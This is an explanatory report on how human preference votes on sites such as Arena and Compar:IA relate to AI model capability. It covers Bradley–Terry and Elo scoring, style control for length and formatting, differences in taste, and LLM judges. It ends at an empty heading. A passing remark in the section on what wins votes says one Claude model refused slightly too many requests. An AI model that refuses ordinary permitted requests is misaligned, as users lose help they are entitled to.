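# Human Preference Ratings as a Measure of AI Capability, and the Effect of User Expectations

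## What preference ratings are and what they are asked to measure

A preference judgement is a person's statement that one AI answer or model is better than another, or a rating of how good it is. Companies, journalists and researchers collect these judgements in large numbers and use them as evidence of how capable AI models are, especially large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, list some of the decisions that depend on them. Providers watch user ratings for signs that a new release has got worse, buyers choose models from public rankings based on votes, and developers train models on people's judgements of which answers are acceptable.

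People rely on opinion partly because much of what they ask a chatbot to do has no answer key. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with known answers, is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but it can't grade a wedding speech. The obvious alternative is to ask the person who wanted the speech. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper on the best-known voting site, that fixed questions can become contaminated over time, and that for many complex tasks a definitive correct answer is hard or even impossible to establish.

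It is less obvious what that person's answer measures. On the conference poster for *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founders, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". On that view, pleasing the user is the goal, and a preference isn't a proxy for anything else. LMArena, the company that grew out of the site, made a different claim in its January 2026 funding announcement, *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. It wrote that AI laboratories trust the site as a gold standard for "evaluating real-world model performance". A model could satisfy its users and still perform badly if they failed to notice its mistakes, so the second claim needs evidence that the first does not.

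### Four kinds of judgement

In a **blind pairwise vote**, a person sees two answers to the same question, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks one. The person is judging two pieces of text, within minutes of reading them.

A **rating of a named model** comes from someone who knows which model they are judging. Examples include stars in an app store and launch-day posts saying that the new model beats its rival. The rater may have used the model for a month or for ten minutes, and has usually heard something about it before trying it.

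A **satisfaction survey** asks users to rate a past period of use as a whole, for instance on a scale from one to five. The rating depends on what they remember of many separate experiences, and also on things that have little to do with the model, such as the price or the speed of the app.

A **report of one's own speed or success** is a statement such as "it saved me two hours on this". It describes the user's own work, so it isn't strictly a preference judgement, but people cite it as evidence that a model is good. Unlike the other judgements, it has a right answer, because someone could have timed the work to check whether the model saved two hours.

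Expectations affect these judgements in different ways. A blind voter can't favour a famous model without knowing which answer it gave, although anonymity sometimes fails. The other three judgements come from people who normally know which product they used and knew its reputation beforehand.

### Capability, reliability and validity

In this report, capability means how well a model does tasks whose results can be checked without asking whether the user liked them. For example, someone can check whether a program passes its tests or whether a translated contract keeps the delivery date. The definition is deliberately narrow because if it included being liked, ratings would measure capability by definition.

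A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it measures what it is said to measure. A reliable measurement can still be invalid. For example, a kitchen scale with a bowl left on it gives the same wrong weight each time the same bag of flour is weighed. The bowl is a confound, a factor other than the one being measured that shifts the score systematically, so collecting more data does not average it out. When people read ratings as evidence of capability, a confound is anything other than capability that consistently pushes the ratings in one direction.

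The validity of a rating depends on what it is claimed to measure. The share of votes a model wins on a public website may be an excellent measure of what visitors to that website like, but it may not measure what other people would like or how capable the model is. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes from the spring and summer of 2025 by topic and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. A hospital or law firm that chose a model from a ranking based on those votes would be relying heavily on the tastes of programmers.

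### What goes into a rating

It helps to write a rating as a sum:

rating = perceived quality + presentation + personal taste + expectation + noise

Perceived quality is how good the substance of an answer seems to the reader. Chen and colleagues point out that it depends on the answer, the task and how closely the reader scrutinises the answer. A wrong answer that nobody catches has high perceived quality, so even this component measures capability only indirectly. Presentation covers length, layout and tone. The best-known voting site now adjusts for some of this with a statistical method called style control. Personal taste varies between readers, such as whether they want a single line or the reasoning. Tastes average out over many raters only if the raters resemble the people whose opinion matters. Expectation is the part of the rating that comes from what the rater believed about the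 system beforehand.

Noise is everything else, such as a misclick, a bad mood or a vote cast without reading. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts in their data that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Two models' replies to a greeting hardly differ, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases. If the choices were arbitrary, as Jung and colleagues suspect, they had little effect on the models' ranking, because random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between models without reversing them.

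The sum is a simplification. A person who expects great things of a model may read its answers less critically, in which case expectation raises perceived quality and the two terms are no longer separate. The sum still shows why pairwise votes have an advantage. A single rating of one model includes every term, but a vote depends on the difference between two ratings, so anything that adds the same amount to both, such as a judge's harshness, cancels out. Expectation also cancels out if the models' names are hidden, because the voter has no reason to expect more from one answer than the other. If the names are visible, the voter can expect more from one answer, and that difference affects the vote.

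Chen and colleagues have good evidence for this cancelling. On the site they studied, voters can make an absolute judgement by rejecting both answers as bad, or a comparative one by choosing between them. In their model of a vote, each person has a threshold, rejects both answers if even the better one falls below it, and otherwise picks the better one. They analysed about 1.26 million blind votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, in which both models were fixed versions. For the fourteen pairs of models that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Over 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat. Controls for prompts, language and changes to the website did not explain the rise in rejections. Chen and colleagues conclude that voters had become harder to please as AI in general improved. Hiding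 the models' names therefore removes the effect of beliefs about a particular model, but beliefs about how good AI ought to be by now still affect how many answers people reject.

### Arena

Most of this data comes from Arena, a site that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, under the name Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, the group that launched it, also had members from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and two other universities, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published the first ranking, which covered nine models and drew on about 4,700 votes, in *Chatbot Arena* on 3 May 2023.

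The procedure has barely changed since. A visitor types any prompt, and the site passes it to two models and shows the answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison over marks out of ten because they saw no way to get a crowd of strangers to share one grading standard. They also used keywords to filter out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker. The site has a second mode in which visitors choose two named models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes do not count towards the public ranking. In the data that Jung and colleagues studied, the left-hand answer won 35.8% of votes and the right-hand answer won 36.7%; the rest were ties or "both are bad" votes.

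The project became a company, LMArena, in 2025. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*), and on 28 January it changed its name to Arena. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that Arena raised a further $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). By the end of June 2026, Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

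OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). AI laboratories can also enter unreleased models under codenames, so a company can test several private variants before it publishes one. They can pay for detailed analysis of the votes, a service that had brought Arena's annualised revenue to $100 million by June. Arena's *How It Works* explains that Arena also shares some of its users' feedback with developers to help them build better models. A laboratory can therefore adjust a model to suit the same kind of vote that will later be used to rank it.

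Other researchers have copied the format for narrower tasks. Programmers compare code completions in Copilot Arena, and people vote on long, literature-grounded answers to scientific questions in SciArena. *DSArena* (2026) follows both and collects blind votes on complete data-analysis reports.

### From votes to scores

Thousands of votes between dozens of models do not add up to a ranking by themselves. A plain win percentage would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each model a single strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

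P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the two strengths are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. The difference a − b is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Win probabilities depend only on differences between strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change them, and the zero point is a convention.

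For display, Arena puts the strengths on the scale that chess players know as Elo ratings. The conversion in *ArtifactArena* (2026), a ranking of objects that models design, is the usual one: multiply each strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and add 1,000. In these units the formula takes the form that *Elo Uncovered* (2023) gives for language models, with R for the rating:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

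A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time. A lead of 400 points means that A wins about 91% of the time, or odds of ten to one.

Arena first used the Elo method, which adjusts both ratings slightly after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. Most language models don't change after release, so Arena switched to the Bradley–Terry method, which gives every vote equal weight whenever it was cast. It counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update to the site's users, announced the change. The new scores were steadier, and the margins of error were more accurate.

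The gaps between the top models are now very small. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the first week of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the overall table with 1507 points, give or take 5, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505, give or take 4. A two-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.3%. All of the top ten scored at least 1492, so the leader would be expected to win only about 52 out of 100 votes against the tenth model. Next to each model's rank, Arena prints the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow.

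Those margins account only for chance variation in who voted on what. In the 2023 update, for example, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March of that year had a rating of 1201, and the June version had 1152. By the formula above, people should have preferred the older version about 57% of the time. LMSYS offered three possible explanations. Visitors' habits or prompts might have changed between the two periods. The March version had left the site before newer models arrived, so the two versions had faced different opponents. Or people might really have liked the older version better. More votes of the same kind would have narrowed the margins of error without showing which explanation was right. LMSYS instead put the March version back on the site, so that both versions faced the same voters and opponents. After about 1,000 new votes, the older version was still doing well, which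 counts against the first two explanations, though LMSYS did not consider the question settled.

### Why more votes do not remove a confound

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between noise and a confound. Suppose model A is slightly better than model B and wins 52% of blind votes. The odds are 52 to 48, the log-odds are 0.08, and the Elo gap is 14 points, about the distance from first to tenth place in the September table. With only 100 votes, B would come out ahead by chance nearly a third of the time. This error is noise, and collecting more votes removes it.

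Suppose the same people now vote with the names showing, and the excellent reputation of B's company moves the log-odds by 0.2 in B's favour. A's advantage of 0.08 becomes a deficit of 0.12, so A wins only 47% of the votes. Both columns of the table give the chance that B finishes ahead, which is the wrong result.

| Number of votes | Names hidden (A wins 52% on average) | Names shown (A wins 47% on average) |
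|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | practically 0% | practically 100% |

More votes make the order of the models more certain, whether that order is right, as it is when the names are hidden, or wrong, as it is when they are shown. With the names shown, the margin of error at 100,000 votes is about 0.3 percentage points either side of 47%, so the wrong order is beyond doubt. The result accurately describes how these people vote when they can see the names, but it doesn't show which model is better.

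The figure of 0.2 is assumed for this example, and the actual size of such shifts has to be measured. But 0.2 is a modest shift. It would turn an even contest into a 55–45 one, which few people would notice from their own use. It also equals 35 Elo points, more than twice the spread of the whole September top ten, so a confound of this size is enough to decide the order of models that close together.

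A confound can also affect votes when the models' names are hidden. If B wrote longer answers and voters consistently preferred length, the same shift could appear in blind votes. A confound can also favour the better model, which leaves the ranking correct but makes the gap too large. Vote totals alone don't show whether a confound is present. Detecting one requires hiding what was visible, equalising what differed, or comparing the votes with a measurement that doesn't depend on opinion.

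The first question is whether ratings track capability, so that the models people prefer also do better on work that can be checked. This question applies to every kind of judgement, including blind votes. The second is how much of a rating was fixed before the person used the model. This matters most for ratings of named models, satisfaction surveys and reports of time saved, where people usually know what they are using and have already heard how good it is.

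## What makes people vote for an answer

A blind voter sees only two pieces of text, so the vote can depend only on the text and the voter. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked among the leaders on Chatbot Arena, which made people wonder which features of the text were winning votes. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a newsletter article, noted that nobody would expect the model near the top three in a ranking of peak ability. Reading through its contests with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the writer saw that GPT-4o mini wrote in lists and short lines, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

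Reading individual contests can suggest an explanation. Working out how much each feature matters takes a statistical model of many votes at once.

### Style control

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024. It keeps the two models' strengths, a and b, from the Bradley–Terry formula and adds a term for each way in which the two answers differ on the page:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …))

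Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) used four features: length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. It divided each difference by the total for both answers, so 20 extra tokens give a value of 0.33 (20/60) when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 (20/1,020) when they have 500 and 520. It then rescaled the results so that one unit of d is one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference.

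Each coefficient γ is the change in the log-odds of A winning when A's answer has one standard deviation more of that feature than B's, with the models and the other features unchanged. The strengths a and b now estimate how the models would fare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

The length coefficient depends mainly on whether a model wins more often than is usual for it when it writes more than usual. A model that is both wordy and good does not create a length coefficient by itself, because its strength already accounts for its usual win rate.

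Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, enough to raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 56%. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, each adding less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out, the list coefficient rose to 0.111 and the bold coefficient to 0.056, presumably because long answers contain more of both.

The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and xAI's Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed in first place.

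In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, using a language model to sort answers by tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy the insults. After Arena controlled for tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

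Voters also tend to prefer answers that cite more sources. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied about 12,000 votes on models that search the web and found a coefficient of 0.209 for the number of sources cited. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Voters apparently gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones, most likely because few voters opened the links.

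### How much accuracy counts

None of these statistical models accounts for whether the answer was right. If longer answers are right more often, style control attributes some of the effect of accuracy to length. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) includes both accuracy and style in its model. It uses 128,317 English-language Arena contests between 105 language models, from June to August 2024 and April to July 2025.

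An LLM judge (a language model that scores answers in place of a person) graded every answer for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. A 10 means every checkable claim is correct and any code would run. A 6 or 7 allows for a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong or made up. The judge's instructions were to ignore style, length and tone.

Fradkin and colleagues then estimated what each answer was worth to the voter. In simplified form:

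value = model effect + (tastes × style features) − (accuracy weight × loss from inaccuracy)

The style part covers thirteen features, including length, tables, emoji, links and hedging. The model effect covers whatever else makes one model's answers more popular than another's. The loss is zero for a score of 10 and grows as the score falls. The votes determine the size of each step. Tastes and the accuracy weight can vary between voters. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing A over B depends on the difference in their values. A voter can also reject both answers.

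Accuracy had the largest effect of any factor measured, but most of that effect came from differences among low scores. When a voter with average tastes compares two answers alike in style and source, a perfect answer beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time. An answer scored 7 beats one scored 3 in 73% of votes, and an answer scored 0 almost never wins. The full set of estimated losses gives a perfect answer the following chances of winning.

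| Score of the opposing answer | Votes won by an answer scored 10 |
|---|---|
| 9 | 53% |
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 1 | 95% |

An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, but otherwise the same, wins 60% of the time. That means roughly three times as long, judging by the spread of lengths in this data, where a tenth of answers had 81 tokens or fewer and a tenth had 1,700 or more. This difference in length affects the win rate slightly more than the difference between a score of 7 and a score of 10. Together, the two estimates imply that a flawed answer scored 7 would beat a perfect answer a third of its length about 52% of the time.

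This matters because most answers score near the top of the scale. The judge scored 69% of them 7 or higher, and 82% in a separate set of answers from ten of the stronger models. When two good models are compared, voters often barely respond to the difference in accuracy, so style can have more influence on the vote.

The votes don't show why the curve is so flat at the top. People may miss minor errors, or notice them and not mind. Accuracy also counts for less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. With a typical increase in that tendency, a perfect answer's win rate against one scored 7 drops from 57% to 54%.

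The judge also makes mistakes. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore a sample of 1,400 contests. The two judges put 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high). They agreed well on high scores, but the second judge put only 46% of the first judge's middle-band answers in the middle band. They also disagreed more often on very long prompts and answers, where checking is hardest. Random errors in a measurement usually make its effect look smaller, so voters may respond to accuracy somewhat more than these figures suggest.

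The newest votes are from July 2025, and Fradkin and colleagues say that the latest models are much better than those in their sample. If newer models make fewer gross errors, more contests will fall on the flat part of the curve, and style could decide a larger share of votes. This is an extrapolation, and voters could also have become fussier about small errors.

### Bold text and vocabulary on Compar:IA

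Compar:IA, a site run by the French government, provides a more recent test with different visitors. It opened to the public in October 2024 and works much like Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, and compared 116 models. They reconstructed each answer as it stood when the user voted, leaving out anything the model wrote later.

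They report each coefficient as the change in the odds of winning when a feature differs by one standard deviation. For example, a 19% increase in the odds turns an even contest into a 54–46 one. The table shows the results as they fitted more features together.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
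| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The last column uses somewhat fewer votes because some answers lacked a language measurement, but this does not explain the shrinkage. On those same votes, the figure for bold text was 20.4% before length and language were added.

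The estimates shrink because the features tend to occur together. Suppose that voters cared only about length, and that long answers usually contained more lists. Lists would appear to win votes if they were analyzed alone, but the effect would vanish once length was added to the model. In the real data, lists lose nearly all of their apparent effect in this way. The estimate for each feature therefore depends on which others are in the model, and it doesn't measure how much adding that feature would raise an answer's chances of winning.

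The effects of bold text and vocabulary variety were the most robust. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the share of different words in a 50-word window that slides along the text, which makes it almost independent of total length. The effect of variety remained when they used another measure of it (+12.7%), left out function words such as "the" and "of" (+11.7%), or left out capitalised words (+13.3%). They don't call it rich vocabulary, because an answer full of specific technical terms would also score highly.

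Bold text had a much weaker effect in longer conversations, where the visitor had written at least two messages before voting. These conversations accounted for about 11% of the votes. In the analysis of formatting alone, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% in single-message contests and by 7.4% in longer ones. With all the features included, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of vocabulary variety barely changed, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

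Bold text may help voters choose when they have little else to go on, and matter less once they have seen how each model handles a follow-up. The difference could also come from who continues, since visitors decide that for themselves. Those who continue may have harder problems or more patience, and might have ignored bold text after the first answer too.

Adjusting for formatting alone dropped Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th place and lifted GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The site's public leaderboard uses a different set of votes and its own version of style control. When Zilinskas and colleagues switched that control on in July 2026, GPT-5.3 went from 47th to 1st, and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

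### Bias or part of a good answer

Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that adjusting the ranking brought it closer to capability benchmarks, and the size of the adjustment is not evidence that it was correct. A reader who already thought GPT-5.3 was the best model would find the adjusted ranking more believable, but that belief did not come from these votes.

Two explanations predict the same coefficients. Formatting may sway voters whatever the answer contains, so that style control removes a bias. But the ability that produces a good answer may also produce a clear structure, and controlling for style would then remove part of what made the answer good. LMSYS gave an example of the second explanation when it introduced the method. An answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step is longer than a bare result and more likely to be right. When such answers win, the regression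 attributes the wins to their length.

Several patterns in the data at least partly fit the second explanation. On Compar:IA, models with higher unadjusted ratings tend to use more formatting (correlation 0.60). Code blocks are associated with winning in coding tasks (+13.1%) and losing in writing tasks (−6.1%), as we would expect if voters liked formatting when it is useful. However, Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks by a rough keyword method. Extra length helps much more among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%), perhaps because very short answers leave something out.

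In Fradkin and colleagues' data, the link between a model's benchmark score and its popularity shrinks by about half when the analysis controls for the accuracy and style of its answers. More capable models apparently get some of their votes because their answers are more accurate and better laid out.

Liu (2026) used about 98,000 Arena votes to test how well eleven surface features, such as word count and bold text, predict the winner without any information about what the answers said. Given a randomly chosen win and a randomly chosen loss, the predictor ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the figure was 58.5%, compared with 53% for predictions based on which models were competing. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

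That claim goes further than the evidence supports. Two models with the same average win rate can still give answers of different quality to the same prompt, and the better answer may also be the better organised one. Comparing models with equal win rates therefore does not control for the quality of individual answers.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing an answer's formatting but not its words. They would remove the bold and header formatting from one answer, then randomly assign voters to see either the plain or the formatted version against the same opposing answer. Any difference in the win rate would be an effect of the formatting. Running the test both after one message and after several would also show whether bold text loses its influence as a conversation goes on. LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still asking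 arenas to run them in September 2026.

Even if that experiment showed that formatting wins votes, it would not show why. Formatting may look professional, or it may help people find what they need. To tell these apart, researchers would also have to measure how well readers use the answer, for example whether they find the right figure faster or make fewer mistakes when they follow the instructions. If formatting affected votes but not how well readers used the answer, that would be a clear case of bias.

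The effect of length is harder to test than that of formatting, because a longer answer normally contains more content. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers chose between pairs of legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 tasks at three intended levels of quality. The document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so the lawyers might have been choosing based on length.

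Yang and colleagues therefore brought 12 of the lawyers back to judge 300 pairs again. The better document in each pair stayed the same. The weaker one, which had been shorter, was replaced with a newly generated version that was longer than the better document by about the same amount. The share of choices for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If the swap reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, the two figures can be split into a quality part Q and a length part L:

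50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. With equal lengths, the lawyers would have chosen the better document 57% of the time, so length would account for about two-thirds of its original advantage. But the margins of error are wide enough that quality's share of that advantage could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

Yang and colleagues point out that the assumption is also doubtful, because the longer version of the weaker document may have contained more useful analysis. The experiment shows that even experts' preferences can reverse when the weaker document becomes the longer one, but not that the experts were wrong to change their minds.

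Other experiments isolate the effect of presentation more cleanly but don't measure blind votes. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of the explanations accompanying a model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is about as close as this research comes to showing an effect of length alone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding an explanation tended to raise people's evaluation of a response whether or not it was accurate.

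Presentation can affect how people judge an answer even when it isn't part of the answer itself, as with the speed at which text appears. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), participants imagined writing with AI tools that displayed text at different speeds. They thought most highly of the text that appeared at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read.

### Differences in taste

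A win rate also doesn't show how preferences differ between voters. If model A wins 54% of its contests with model B, every voter may lean slightly towards A, or 54% of voters may always prefer A and the other 46% always prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same scores in both cases, but in the second case the ranking is wrong for the 46% who prefer B.

Fradkin and colleagues' model estimates how much users' tastes vary as well as the average, and on some features users are close to evenly split. A voter with average tastes prefers an answer with a table over the same answer without one 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer no table. About 46% dislike emoji, while only 9% prefer shorter answers. An adjustment for length therefore corrects for a taste that nearly everyone shares, unlike an adjustment for tables or emoji.

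Voters also differ in how much they care about accuracy. The main estimate is that 16% give it no weight, while a voter at the 75th percentile weighs it 1.6 times as heavily as the average voter. The 16% figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. A model in which 10% of voters mildly prefer them fits the votes equally well. A third model, which sorts voters into three groups, fits better than either. In it, 35% of voters give accuracy a weight close to zero, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it more than five times the average.

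People vary a lot in all three versions, but the estimated number who ignore accuracy differs between them. Some of those who seem to ignore it may have been voting on answers that the LLM judge had scored wrongly.

To see how differences in taste affect a ranking, Fradkin and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from their estimates and compared ten models on 4,916 prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model for the average user. If each user had to pick one model for everything, it would be the best choice for 47% of them. The other 53% would do better with Grok 4, DeepSeek V3 or another of the ten.

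A system given all ten answers to each prompt and the user's tastes could pick one that beat Gemini's answer 65% of the time. The models it chose averaged 63 on benchmarks, compared with Gemini's 70. Given only the prompt, the system would win 54% of the time.

Much of this difference is easy to change. When Fradkin and colleagues told Gemini what a user liked, such as short answers or tables, its answers were predicted to beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time by that user's tastes and 49% of the time by the average user's. These predictions come from estimated tastes, not new votes, and depend heavily on how much people value links. But if a few lines of instruction can matter this much, a ranking of models partly reflects their default styles.

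Votes from real individuals seem to show even larger differences. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. Under the Elo method, these personal rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Under the Bradley–Terry method, the average was only 0.04, or almost no relationship. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings fail most users.

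The second figure reflects small samples more than taste. The data covered 20 models, which makes 190 possible pairs, and the users had written an average of 59 different prompts. With so few votes, a model that won its only contest has no finite Bradley–Terry strength, because assuming a higher strength always fits the data better. The Elo method avoids such extremes because each vote moves a rating only slightly. Both methods used the same votes from the same people, so differences in taste can't explain the gap between 0.43 and 0.04. Even if all 115 people had identical preferences, noise would keep the first figure below 1.

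Arena's data rarely link one person's votes over time, so some of the variation that Fradkin and colleagues attribute to differences between users may come from the same people wanting different things on different days.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) could test this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* because their data, from late 2023, covered about six conversations with each of 1,396 people. Participants rated up to four answers to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. Length again had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.6 points per standard deviation.

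People differed consistently, most of all in how much they rewarded length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight. But six conversations were too few to determine one person's tastes. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher, adding personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved it by 1.11 points.

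The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 65% win rate assumes exact information about each user's tastes. When Fradkin and colleagues' simulated system had to estimate those tastes from votes, it gained 29% of the benefit of having that information after 10 comparisons and 58% after 40. Those figures also assume that tastes don't change.

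## How closely preference rankings agree with measured accuracy

A preference ranking combines thousands of votes. It can put the most accurate models first even when length and bold text sway many of those votes, because these features may help most models about equally. To test whether preference agrees with accuracy, researchers also rank the same models by how many questions they answer correctly and compare the two rankings.

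Studies that compare preference rankings with accuracy rankings often report a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The share of model pairs that appear in opposite orders in the two rankings is easier to picture. It is 0% for identical rankings and about 50% for unrelated ones.

### Language models as judges

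The closest agreement comes from *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026), in which language models did the judging. Remeli and Hardt used five benchmarks with known answers: MMLU Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school maths problems), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that the models had to write out an answer. They then gave a judge pairs of answers to the same question, without showing it the correct answer, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to its choices to rank between 10 and 27 models, depending on the benchmark.

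On four of the five benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between the preference and accuracy rankings was above 0.9, and the two rankings disagreed on the order of only 6% to 9% of model pairs. On SimpleQA, they disagreed on about 20% of pairs. The judge, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, could answer only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. When the judge was OpenAI's o3, which could answer 59%, the rankings disagreed on only about 9% of pairs. With Microsoft's phi-4, which could answer about as few questions as gpt-oss-20b, they disagreed on 42%, not far from the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

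The agreement is surprising because in almost 60% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not settle the choice. An invented example shows how the ranking survives. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 56% of questions and both are wrong on 6%, which makes 62% of comparisons uninformative. Only A is right on 24%, and only B on 14%. If the judge finds the right answer 80% of the time when there is one to find, and otherwise flips a coin, then

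A's share of wins = 0.62 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.2 = 53%

If the coin flips are fair, they only shrink A's lead, as arbitrary votes on greetings do. But a mild, consistent preference for B's style can erase it. If the judge picks B in 55% of the comparisons that correctness can't decide, A's share drops to 49.9%, despite its ten-point advantage in accuracy.

In Remeli and Hardt's data, the judge, o3, mostly favoured the more accurate model even on uninformative pairs of answers, where both were right or both were wrong. A ranking based only on these pairs put 16% of pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with about 10% for a ranking based on all the data. One reason for this preference was "echo", which occurs when a model fails to stop after its final answer and keeps repeating it, or invents further questions and answers those too. Remeli and Hardt added echo to answers that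 had none. Before the change, o3 chose the first answer in 65% of uninformative pairs. It chose that answer 29% of the time when echo was added to it, and 81% when echo was added to the other answer. Echo had no detectable effect on pairs with exactly one correct answer.

Echo is a fault of weak models. Remeli and Hardt found it in 98% of one very small model's answers on BIG-Bench Hard and in none of GPT-4o's. Echo therefore helps separate bad models from decent ones, but not rank today's leading models, which rarely make this kind of mistake.

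They also adjusted for length, formatting and the judge's possible preference for models from its own company, and the rankings barely changed. The main analysis left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which makes high agreement easier to get. When they put those models back for GSM8K, increasing the number of models from 27 to 41, agreement fell only slightly.

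No people voted in this study. Remeli and Hardt asked the judges which answer they were more confident was correct, whereas Arena visitors choose the better answer and decide for themselves what "better" means. The study shows that comparisons can recover an accuracy ranking when the judge is trying to pick the accurate answer, but it doesn't show that people's votes do so.

### Votes from people

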